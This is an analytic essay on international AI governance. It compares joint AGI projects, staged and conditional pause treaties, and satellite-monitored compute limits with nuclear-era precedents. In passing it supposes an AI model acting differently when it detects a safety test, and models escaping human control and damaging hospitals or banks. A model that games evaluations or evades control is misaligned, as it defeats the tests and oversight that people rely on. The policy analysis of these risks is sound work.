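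Forethought would put half the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, in case the American government tried to take over. The United States would therefore have to let foreign leaders turn off some of its most valuable infrastructure. If any one of the nine founders could do this alone, and each had a 2% chance of doing so in any year, the chance of a shutdown would be 17% a year. Requiring several founders to act together would reduce that risk but make the switches slower to use in an emergency.

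The model weights need protection too, because a switch is useless once someone has copied them. Under the same proposal, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree to unlock them. Six allies could therefore in principle unlock the weights against American wishes. An American president would have to accept this, and the allies would have to believe that the United States had not kept an unencrypted copy.

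### Votes and vetoes

Forethought gives the United States 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% is reserved for countries that obey the limits on training, and the remaining 23% is for sale. Countries vote in proportion to their shares, while companies can buy shares but can't vote. A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States would usually get its way. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

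The American and other founding shares add up to 67%, just enough to pass a major decision if every share carries a vote. If companies bought all of the 23%, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77, or 67.5%. That would give it a two-thirds majority by itself, restrained only by the rule about founders' consent. Allies would need to settle which shares count before they signed.

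China's position would be much weaker. If it bought every share on offer and received its part of the reserved 10%, it would have about 24% of the votes, too few to block anything. It would have no part of the encrypted weights and no shutdown switch. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it assumes the US would refuse to include it, and leaves Taiwan out to make Chinese membership more likely. Even so, China would have to give up its own frontier projects for a minority share in an American-led one. It might agree if it were losing the race badly and believed the promises that members would not use AI against its sovereignty, but it would surely refuse if it thought it could catch up.

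Giving both powers a veto would be fairer to China, but then either could stop the project. They would also have to agree on how the AI should behave. Its answers to questions about Taiwan would be a daily diplomatic problem, and letting one side's armed forces use it would be a far larger one.

### Staff and what they take home

Checking a project's staff is harder than checking its buildings. Hausenloy and colleagues propose background checks, monitoring of employees' private lives, dividing work so that few people understand all of it, and possible prison sentences for those who reveal secrets. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, proposes that it hire talented researchers from around the world while meeting national security standards. These aims conflict, because American agencies would be reluctant to clear many Chinese scientists, and China would be just as suspicious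 of Americans. If each country vetted its own citizens, each could send spies. The transparency–security trade-off is more severe than under a pause, because colleagues learn much more from each other than inspectors learn from visits.

Even close allies have had this problem. Klaus Fuchs joined the American atomic bomb project in 1943 as a member of a British team. The Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy, and he passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

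Britain's experience also shows that a departing partner can take knowledge with it. In August 1946 a new American law cut off nearly all nuclear cooperation, even with Britain. The British scientists had already gone home with much of what they had learned, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. It needed six years partly because it had to build reactors and plants. A state leaving an AI project might need much less time, because the ideas are easier to take away and it may already have the chips. If the project's methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, and outsiders made no progress, a member that left after two years would need a ninth as much computation as a state that had never joined.

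Hausenloy and colleagues would forbid former staff by contract to work on similar projects. A researcher who went home to work for their government would have little to fear from this, since that government's own courts would have to enforce the contract. Brundage suggests dividing up the technical secrets so that a single defector can't take them all, but admits that too much division could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. Forethought's draft treaty has no terms for withdrawal, and its members would need terms covering the staff, the chips on the departing state's territory and that state's part of the encrypted weights.

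### Sharing the benefits and closing national projects

The first results might be easy to share. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the consortium to begin with narrow scientific systems, and letting one more country use a new medicine's formula costs almost nothing. Profits are harder to divide. Forethought reserves 10% of shares for cooperative countries, with half split equally and half by population. If the project made $1 trillion and all of roughly 190 countries qualified, the equal half would give each about $260 million. India, with about 18% of the world's people, would receive another $9 billion. These payments would be generous gifts from states that could keep the money, and their legislatures would have to keep approving them.

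Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members could instead benefit in proportion to what they contribute, in money or in kind. This would please the countries that contribute most but give poorer ones less reason to stop their own work.

Closing national projects is probably the hardest condition. MAGIC would end frontier development at every American and Chinese company. Forethought would allow supervised training runs above 10^27 FLOP, provided they did not give the AI a meaningful ability to automate AI research. That threshold is about twice the estimated compute used to train Grok 4 in 2025, so companies could keep working at that scale. The joint project would hire one or more of them to do its development, and the companies it did not hire would have strong reason to lobby against it.

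### Is it harder to accept than a pause?

| | Pause | Joint project that replaces national ones |
|---|---|---|
| Stop frontier work at home | Yes | Yes |
| Let others check | Yes | Yes |
| Share methods and models | No, except what inspectors happen to learn | Yes, at least in part |
| Agree on what AI is for | Only on what to forbid | Yes |
| Gain from new AI in the meantime | No | Yes, if the project succeeds |

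An exclusive joint project requires everyone outside it to pause, and it places several further demands on its members. The counterargument is that a joint project offers governments the technology as well as the safety they would get from a pause. Hausenloy and colleagues think states that would otherwise be left behind would join to gain a say in AI and a share of its benefits. In a comment on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one contributor adds that members would have less reason to build their own frontier AI.

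The earlier model of two rivals shows when a joint project is easier to accept than a pause. In that model, a state gained 10 by racing alone and lost 100 in a catastrophe, so restraint made sense only if racing carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. Suppose a joint project gives each state a gain of 6 but has a 2% chance of causing the catastrophe itself. Cooperation is then worth 4 on average, and the cutoff falls from 10% to 6%. If the project's risk is 8%, cooperation is worth −2 and the cutoff rises to 12%, so the project is harder to accept than a pause.

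Sharing the project's gains makes the deal more attractive, but sharing its methods can also undo that benefit by making it more attractive to leave. Suppose the project's risk is back at 2% and what a member learns inside would raise its gain from leaving and racing alone from 10 to 18. The cutoff is then 14%.

Supporters of a joint project and supporters of a pause disagree mainly about whether the project's own risk would be small. Scher and colleagues reject a joint project because nobody, including an international body, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Hausenloy and colleagues answer that MAGIC would stop and wait whenever it could not prove its systems safe. This is a good safeguard, but while the project waited, its members would receive little of the new technology that had persuaded them to join.

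### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only nuclear power, with about nine bombs. A committee of American officials and scientists had concluded that inspectors could not reliably stop states from misusing national nuclear plants. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage all the dangerous work, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. Any such plant under national control would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge its purpose. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that no country would gain too much by seizing those on its territory. Forethought's division of data centres follows similar reasoning.

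Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, took a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system of control was working.

Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet reply five days later. He proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy their existing bombs within three months of its taking effect. States would punish violations under their own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. Each government wanted the other to give up its advantage first. The American plan would have had the Soviet Union open its territory and stop its nuclear work while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have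 had the United States destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. By 1948 the talks were deadlocked, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

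The Baruch Plan might well have failed even if Baruch had softened his stand on the veto, which his critics blamed for the failure. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and an authority with mostly pro-Washington members would have managed industry inside his closed country. A leading state that offers to share control while keeping its lead until the end will look to its rival much as the United States looked to the Soviet Union in 1946. For AI, Brundage proposes that members work together first on secure chips and data centres, then on safety, and only afterwards pool their work on more capable AI. This order might help because the early steps expose less, though China might still doubt that the last one would ever come.

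### CERN and ITER

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, so members had few secrets to protect. Sharing a machine that none could easily afford alone had almost no downside. When Yugoslavia left in 1961, it lost access to the equipment and took away nothing that endangered the others. CERN is good evidence that states can jointly run expensive science for decades, but weak evidence that they could do the same with a technology that each might use against the others. Its openness also has political limits. CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

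ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, comes closer because rivals belong to it. Mikhail Gorbachev suggested such a project to Ronald Reagan in 1985, and the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the European Union signed the agreement in 2006. Russia has remained a member throughout the war in Ukraine. All the members have access to the technology, but commercial fusion power was decades away when they signed, and nobody expected the reactor to change the balance of power. Superintelligence might arrive within a few years and change that balance.

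ITER's governance was still difficult. France and Japan both wanted to host the reactor, and Japan gave way in 2005 in return for about a fifth of the staff positions, although it would pay only about a tenth of the cost. The United States left in the late 1990s and returned in 2003. Under the final agreement, members other than the host may withdraw after ten years but still owe their share of the construction costs. Governments also wanted their own factories to make the parts so that they could learn how, which contributed to long delays. The reactor was due to start in 2016, and its managers now aim for 2034. An AI project that divided its work in the same way would soon fall behind any company or state outside it.

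Intelsat is a better precedent for speed and commercial value. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats it as proof that states can jointly build an important technology. The United States held about 61% of Intelsat at first, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 reduced American control. But Intelsat was mainly a project of the United States and friendly states, and the Soviet bloc set up its own satellite organisation in 1971.

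### Laws against working with China

American law already restricts much of what a joint project with China would involve. Congress first passed the Wolf Amendment in 2011 and has renewed it in its spending laws. It bars NASA and the White House science office from using their funds to cooperate bilaterally with China unless Congress authorises it or they certify that it creates no risk of transferring sensitive technology. The amendment doesn't cover most agencies that work on AI, but it shows how far legislators have gone in a less sensitive field. China was never a partner in the International Space Station and has built its own station.

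U.S. Treasury regulations that took effect in January 2025 bar Americans from many investments in Chinese AI developers, including joint ventures, if the AI is for military use or its training uses more than a set amount of computation. Under U.S. export law, showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in California can count as exporting it to China. When the United States and China renewed their general science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research, and the United States said the agreement would not support work on critical technologies such as AI.

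China's draft export controls could similarly stop its companies from sending restricted models to a shared site. A joint project would therefore need new legislation in the United States as well as approval of the agreement. Legislators would have to vote openly to give China technology that they had spent years trying to keep from it. A project among allies would face fewer of these barriers.

The ideas circulating before the September 2026 summit were much more modest than a joint project. Elon Musk suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models before release (Ruberry, 2026, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*). Companies could do that without sharing their model weights or agreeing on what to build.

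## Starting with smaller or conditional agreements

Some supporters of an AI treaty accept that governments aren't ready for one and suggest starting with less. A staged agreement would begin with sharing information and add limits later. A conditional agreement would let companies carry on until a defined danger sign appeared. Governments could also limit only what their own satellites and spies can see, which would avoid the argument over inspectors.

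| Design | What it makes easier | What it leaves for later | How it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged agreement | Trust, because neither side gives up much at first | The decision to stop | The early stages never lead to limits |
| Conditional agreement | Consent from leaders who disagree about the danger | Stopping once the sign appears | Governments dispute the sign, or it comes too late |
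| Limit watched from outside | Inspection, because nobody has to open a building | Finding hidden sites | The limit is too loose to matter |

### Building up in stages

In an appendix to their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues describe six stages by which the United States and China might reach the proposed halt. They call this "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

| Stage | What governments would do | New political demand |
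|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | Declare some uses of AI off limits, such as being the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids; start tracking chips | Very little |
| 2. Communication | Set up secure channels; exchange confidential yearly reports on major systems; announce large training runs in advance | Telling a rival where data centres are and what they can do |
| 3. Limits and trials | Negotiate the ban on large training runs; test ways of checking chips together | Trial inspections |
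| 4. Halt | Put the full agreement into effect | Stopping companies, admitting inspectors, winning approval at home |
| 5. Research | Work on making superintelligence safe | Staying in, possibly for decades |
| 6. Restart | Build superintelligence with the safeguards found | Agreeing that it is safe |

A president could carry out the first two stages without a Senate vote. The two governments have already started on the second stage by setting up the incident channel in September 2026.

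A slow start would also leave time to develop methods of inspection. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states could already verify a project that pools their resources. They thought states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. The work might take less time, because they deliberately assumed difficult conditions, such as companies training large models across many small sites.

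However, none of the first three stages slows AI down, and almost all the political difficulty comes in the fourth. Modest agreements have sometimes led to real limits. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer committed its members to little more than research and cooperation, and the Montreal Protocol added limits 30 months later. But scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in the meantime. The AI summits that began at Bletchley in 2023 have had less success. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a non-binding statement.

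Talks can also produce little because the wrong people attend. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes the US–China meeting in Geneva in May 2024 as "a mismatch". The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

Delay increases the danger even if each stage succeeds. If the first three stages take 18 months each, the halt begins after four and a half years. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a training run at the 10^24 FLOP limit will by then achieve what takes about 140 times as much computation today, or nearly seven times what GPT-4 used. A staged agreement therefore needs a limit that falls each year, or it will freeze AI at a far more dangerous level than its drafters intended.

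MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises against smaller steps that let AI research continue, on the grounds that the situation is already out of control and may not become clearer in time.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement that would be useful even if no others followed. Each side would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, but neither would have to limit their size. This would reduce the risk of a nasty surprise. Daley thinks the agreement is plausible only while neither side expects a short lead to become permanent, because a side that was ahead and expected this would lose by giving warning. The agreement would still require monitoring, so it wouldn't avoid the dispute over access.

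### Stopping when a danger sign appears

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in Time magazine in November 2024. The treaty's signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training "once we get too close to loss of control". National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would decide when that point had been reached.

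*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) develops this into a fuller proposal. The institutes would set a compute threshold, and any model above it would need audits during development. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, through loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, member states would have to make sure its development was paused.

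A conditional treaty is attractive because leaders need not agree now about how dangerous AI is. An American president who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% and a Chinese leader who puts it at 5% could both sign, because the Chinese leader would expect the trigger never to be met. The treaty would also cost companies little until it was triggered.

Much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues say both that the institutes should be convinced a model is not an unacceptable risk and that a pause follows if the institutes determine that it is one. Inconclusive test results, which are very likely, would meet neither condition. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make such tests valid, reliable and comprehensive.

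The Time article suggests letting companies continue to build more general AI if they show that the risk of losing control is below about 0.002% a year, which it gives as the accepted level for nuclear reactors. Showing this with 95% confidence from experience alone would take about 150,000 years of operation without an accident. Companies would have to rely on theoretical arguments instead, and a government that wanted development to continue could probably find a theory to justify it.

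Finke's criteria for ending an AI limit apply equally well to starting one. A condition should track the real danger, even when companies try to influence the result, and everyone should be able to tell when it has been met. Finke notes that these aims usually conflict. For example, "An AI accident has killed 1,000 people" is easy to recognise but may be met far too late. "A model could escape human control" describes the danger much better, but people would argue endlessly over whether it had been met.

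Governments could agree in advance on which test results would count as convincing evidence. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion by the researcher Luca Righetti to design tests that would clearly persuade policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. This would work better for misuse than for loss of control, because loss of control is much harder to stage safely and a model that detected the test might behave better than usual.

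The institutes might also disagree. Suppose an American and a Chinese institute assess models independently, and each has an 80% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe one to be dangerous.

| Who can trigger a pause | Chance of stopping a dangerous model | Chance of stopping a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Either institute | 96% | 19% |
| Only both together | 64% | 1% |

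Each government would probably want a veto over findings against its own companies, which leads to the lower row. Security rules make the problem worse, because an institute might get full access only to models developed in its own country. China and the United States would then each judge their own models. The institutes' independence is also not secure. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name.

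The version of the pause in Time would halt all potentially unsafe training, whereas the later proposal would pause only the model that failed. The most advanced model is the most likely to fail first, so its owner could have to stop while a rival with a slightly weaker model caught up. This would give the leading state a strong reason to avoid a finding that its model had failed.

Even a clear trigger can fail when it applies to powerful states. In 2003, France and Germany had exceeded the EU's deficit limit of 3% of national output. Nobody seriously disputed the figures, but the other finance ministers voted to suspend the procedure that could have led to fines. A conditional AI treaty would require states to give up much more than a fine, at the moment when they had the most to lose by stopping AI development. Inspecting chips and rehearsing a pause beforehand would improve the treaty's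 chances, but would also make governments less willing to sign it.

### Limits that each side can watch for itself

SALT I worked without inspectors because the superpowers limited launchers, which satellites could count. Governments could try the same with AI by limiting large data centres.

The terms would depend on what satellites can show. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, and Harack and colleagues say a state's own intelligence reveals only the broad shape of a rival's activity, such as its investments in computing and power. It would therefore be impossible to check from outside whether a country was following a rule that forbade training AI but allowed using it for customer service. A limit on each country's total data centre capacity, measured in electrical power, might be practical.

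In the satellite study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a computer program found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four that used less. This was a single study using public images, so intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But the owners weren't trying to hide their data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

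In a hundred days, 10,000 H100s at such sites could perform more than 40 times the computation MIRI would allow, and 100,000 could nearly match Grok 4's estimated total.

A higher limit on training compute is easier to monitor. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* would forbid training runs above 10^27 FLOP. A site that could reach that limit in a hundred days would draw about 230 megawatts, which would make it very hard to hide. But the limit would still allow models more capable than any that existed in 2025.

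Determined governments might look for better places to hide data centers, such as the seabed or old mines. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a site with 100,000 H100s could work on the seabed, though large training runs need constant repairs that are extremely difficult to do there. Repairs would be easier in old mines. Both kinds of site would be easiest to detect during excavation and construction. Scher and colleagues borrow a rule from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that forbids members to interfere with each other's satellites and other monitoring. Adding a ban on deliberate concealment, as that treaty did, would make it a violation in itself to build a roof to hide a cooling plant.

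A power limit would also loosen over time. If each year chips did 40% more work per watt and algorithms improved threefold, the same electricity would achieve nearly 18 times as much after two years. The two governments would have to agree on where to set the limit. A freeze would preserve America's large advantage, and the Soviet Union refused a freeze in 1964 when it was behind. An equal limit would either force America to shut down most of its data centres or let China build many more.

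The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows the risk of choosing limits for convenience. It did not cover underground tests, and although it greatly reduced radioactive fallout, the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after it than before.

Remote measurements can also lead to disputes. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration later accused the Soviets of likely violations based on seismic readings, but many American seismologists thought the official method overestimated Soviet explosions because the rock at the Soviet and American test sites was different. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed to on-site measurements. If a limit is close to the edge of what remote instruments can measure, the parties may end up arguing about inspectors again.

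### Would a serious accident create the will?

Each of these designs puts off the decision to stop, in the hope that leaders will be more willing later. MIRI argues that political will for a policy is often absent until it suddenly appears, and lists a crisis or near miss among the events that could bring it about. Scholefield and colleagues also suspect that people may respond only to concrete harm, and want companies to report incidents so that evidence accumulates.

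The Cuban Missile Crisis is the best example in their favour. Within a year of it, Washington and Moscow had a hotline and a test ban in force. Yet the crisis did not settle their dispute over inspections, and in early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three a year while the Americans wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, rather than figures from technical experts. The two governments never agreed on a number and dropped the part of the ban that needed inspections.

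The history of nuclear inspections gives reason to doubt that an AI accident would persuade countries to open their data centres to foreign inspectors. Finke credits fear of nuclear war with making inspections acceptable under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but those inspections fell mainly on countries without nuclear weapons. The superpowers did not accept compulsory inspections of their own missile bases until the INF Treaty, 25 years after the Cuban missile crisis.

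Other disasters produced even less. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed a binding amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required improvements to older plants. In 2015 the members adopted a nonbinding declaration instead. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a secret Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. An AI company or government might just as easily blame an accident on hackers.

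A frightening event can also speed up a race. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 led the United States to expand its missile programmes, partly because it feared a Soviet lead that did not exist. The Cuban crisis itself had the same effect on the Soviet Union, whose leaders had to back down and then continued a huge build-up of long-range missiles.

The earlier model of two rivals shows how this could happen with AI. Suppose that before an accident, the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the loss from one is 100, and the gain from racing alone is 10. A state whose rival holds back does better by 5 if it races. The accident then convinces everyone that the chance is 20%, but it also reveals how powerful AI has become, which raises the gain from racing alone to 25. The state still does better by 5 if it races, so the accident has made everyone more afraid without changing what they do.

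Whom leaders blame would therefore depend on the details of the accident. They might blame the technology if an American model escaped and damaged both countries' hospitals, but they would be more likely to blame China if a Chinese model crippled American banks. *Introducing Plan A* imagines something less dramatic, in which officials in Washington gradually realise that they have no control while the race continues. That would avoid the problem of blame, but gradual realisations are easy to ignore. An accident could also come too late, as it usually did in Kokotajlo's war games.

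MIRI's claim is fairly convincing for agreements that require few concessions and are already under discussion, such as a hotline, but much less so for a long halt with inspectors. A crisis might push leaders to negotiate, but the terms would still have to protect their secrets.

### How long agreements take

Even willing governments need time to bring an agreement into force. The table shows how long each agreement took from the start of talks to entry into force, and adds that time to January 2027.

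| Agreement | Talks began | In force | Time taken | Same time from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | June 1982 | December 1994 | 12 years 5 months | 2039 |
| Montreal Protocol | January 1982 | January 1989 | 7 years | 2034 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | October 1963 | 5 years | 2031 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | March 1970 | 4 years 7 months | 2031 |
| New START | May 2009 | February 2011 | 1 year 9 months | 2028 |
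| Washington Naval Treaty | November 1921 | August 1923 | 1 year 9 months | 2028 |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | July 1986 | October 1986 | 3 months | 2027 |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took nearly 12 years if counted from 1958, when Ireland first proposed action against the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations. Talks on the Montreal Protocol itself, rather than on the ozone problem generally, began only in December 1986.

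If forecasts of advanced AI are right, there is less time left than many of these agreements took. Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median dates for AI automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033. In February 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if there is no deal. These estimates predate much of the progress of 2026, so the predicted dates may be too late.

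Plan A's deal comes in 2029, so an agreement that took as long as START I would have had to begin in 2016. Part of START I's delay was bad luck, since the Soviet Union broke up after signing it and three more states with nuclear weapons on their territory had to join. But an AI treaty that takes several years to negotiate could easily be delayed by a political upheaval too.

The quick agreements had advantages that an AI halt would lack. Under the notification convention, states only had to report accidents. The Washington treaty needed no inspectors. New START did have inspections, but its negotiators could adapt methods that both countries had used for 15 years under START I. Such methods take a long time to develop. Daley notes that scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring for the 1996 test ban. For AI, Daley proposes much shorter rounds of joint testing, which could begin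 unofficially.

Governments can move fastest without a treaty. In September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow raised fears about who controlled the Soviet arsenal, President Bush announced that the United States would give up its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons without legislative votes or inspections, though American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it promised. An American and a Chinese leader could likewise announce matching six-month pauses in their countries' largest training runs. But short-range nuclear weapons had lost most of their purpose by 1991, whereas AI is becoming more valuable every month.

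A hasty pause might not hold for long. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that cheats by restarting development can reach the old frontier sooner. The lagging country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only about six after two years. That leaves its rival less time to respond, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes more expensive. In the main example, monitoring costs more than the deal is worth after about 19 months. Matching safety research in both countries extends that period to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32, while doubling the cost prevents a deal from starting.

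The figures rest on assumed costs and benefits, so the exact number of months is unreliable, but all of them are much shorter than Plan A's five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. Leaders who agreed to a quick pause with weak checks would have to start negotiating its replacement almost immediately and have it ready before either side's new chips made waiting too dangerous.
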